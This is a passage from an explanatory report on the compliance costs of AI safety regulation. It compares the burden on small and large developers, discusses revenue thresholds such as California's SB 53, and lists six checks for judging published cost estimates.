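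| Quality management system | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Incident reporting, one person-year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Documentation, half a person-year per release | $3,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Share of spending | 0.04% | 1.6% |

Both columns include the cost of any work the developers already do. The small developer pays less than half as much as the large one, but nearly 40 times as large a share of its spending. About three-quarters of the small developer's cost is fixed, compared with about a quarter of the large developer's. If the task list overstates or understates the work by a factor of two, the small developer pays 0.8–3.1% of its spending.

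The gap narrows if the large developer's staff cost more. At $1 million per person-year, its total rises to $9.9 million, or 0.1% of spending, and the small developer's share is then 16 times as large. Both totals for the large developer are well below the middle estimate of $25 million, and the first is also below the low estimate. Estimates made by adding up tasks are usually too low, and this one leaves out the time of the many people who read and argue over a framework before a large company publishes it.

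The second package would be far worse for the small developer. One thorough round of tests costs $4 million in computing, which is 4% of the developer's total spending.

Legislators can avoid most of this by setting a threshold. California's SB 53 sets one at $500 million in revenue, which would presumably spare this developer most of the law's duties. A threshold based on training computation gives less protection, because a small company can cross it with a single large model.

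### Checking someone else's estimate

Six checks will catch most errors in a published cost figure. The third package, at $319 million before delay, shows how much some of them matter.

1. Baseline. Look for a statement of what developers would do without the rule. If there is none, the figure is probably the full cost of the practice. A telltale sign is a charge for something the companies already publish, such as system cards. Leaving out existing practice raises the third package from $319 million to $672 million. The opposite fault is a cost near zero, which usually means that the estimator expects voluntary practice to last forever.

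2. Denominator. Ask what the percentage is a percentage of, and whether the answer stays the same from the calculation to the headline. The EU's 17% began as a share of a €170,000 product and had become a share of an AI system's total expense by the time Marino and Lane cited it. The third package's $319 million is 3.2% of the developer's yearly spending. It is also 64% of $500 million, which is what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on the final training runs of its released models in 2024, out of about $5 billion of research computing. Converting the percentage back into money and people exposes the worst cases, such as a documentation rule that costs twice the payroll.

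3. Source of the multiplier. Follow the citation back to whoever measured something. The trail may end at a survey of opinions, a consultancy's sales material or a figure with no known origin. Several sources that agree may all have copied one of the others, as the British study did with the EU's hours. Check too that the multiplier comes from a similar level of strictness, since a figure for flight controls has little to do with filing a report.

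4. Delay. An estimate that never mentions delay is incomplete for any rule with a check before release. An estimate that counts a full month's revenue for each month of waiting has the opposite problem, because customers go on paying for the old model. For the invented developer that would be $833 million per model instead of $42 million. Adding the full cost of idle chips on top is another sign of an inflated figure.

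5. Range. Be suspicious of a single number, especially one with four or five digits. An average of scenarios, like the $207 million forecast for California's risk assessments, can hide a fourfold spread. A range can also be too wide to be wrong, so look for an explanation of which inputs produce it. If the estimator varied only wages and hours, the range leaves out the inputs that matter most.

6. Author's interest. An interest doesn't make a figure wrong, but it tells the reader where to look. The bad sign is that every doubtful choice leans the same way. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called the cost of compliance "negligible". Its high salaries worked against its own case, but its treatment of chips and its omission of delay helped it. A reader can reverse the doubtful choices one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.
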